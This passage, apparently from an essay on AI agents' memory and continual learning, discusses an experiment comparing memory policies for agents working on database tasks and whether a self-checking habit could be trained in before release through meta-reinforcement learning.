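The same experiment gives some support to Patel's saxophone comparison. Agents learned from the records where things were, but apparently not to check their work, and practice with reward brought some of that habit back. The habit wasn't specific to any database or app, so a developer might be able to train it before release, through meta-reinforcement learning on many series of tasks, and then leave the weights unchanged. The experiment doesn't show whether that would work as well, because its agents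 had no such preparation.

Javed and Sutton's argument is harder to test with a few dozen tasks in an unchanging setting, because most of what an agent needs there may fit into its input. The best memory policy in the comparison could cause problems over a longer period, because it admitted nothing more once the memory was full. If someone had then reorganised the database, the agent would have kept reading about the old layout in every later task, and only its weights could have carried what it learned about the new layout from one task to the next. The alternative policy, which discards the oldest records first, would eventually have replaced those about the old layout, but it also discards old lessons that still hold. When it kept only successes, it averaged 47.9%, slightly below the 49.4% of the policy that stopped admitting them.
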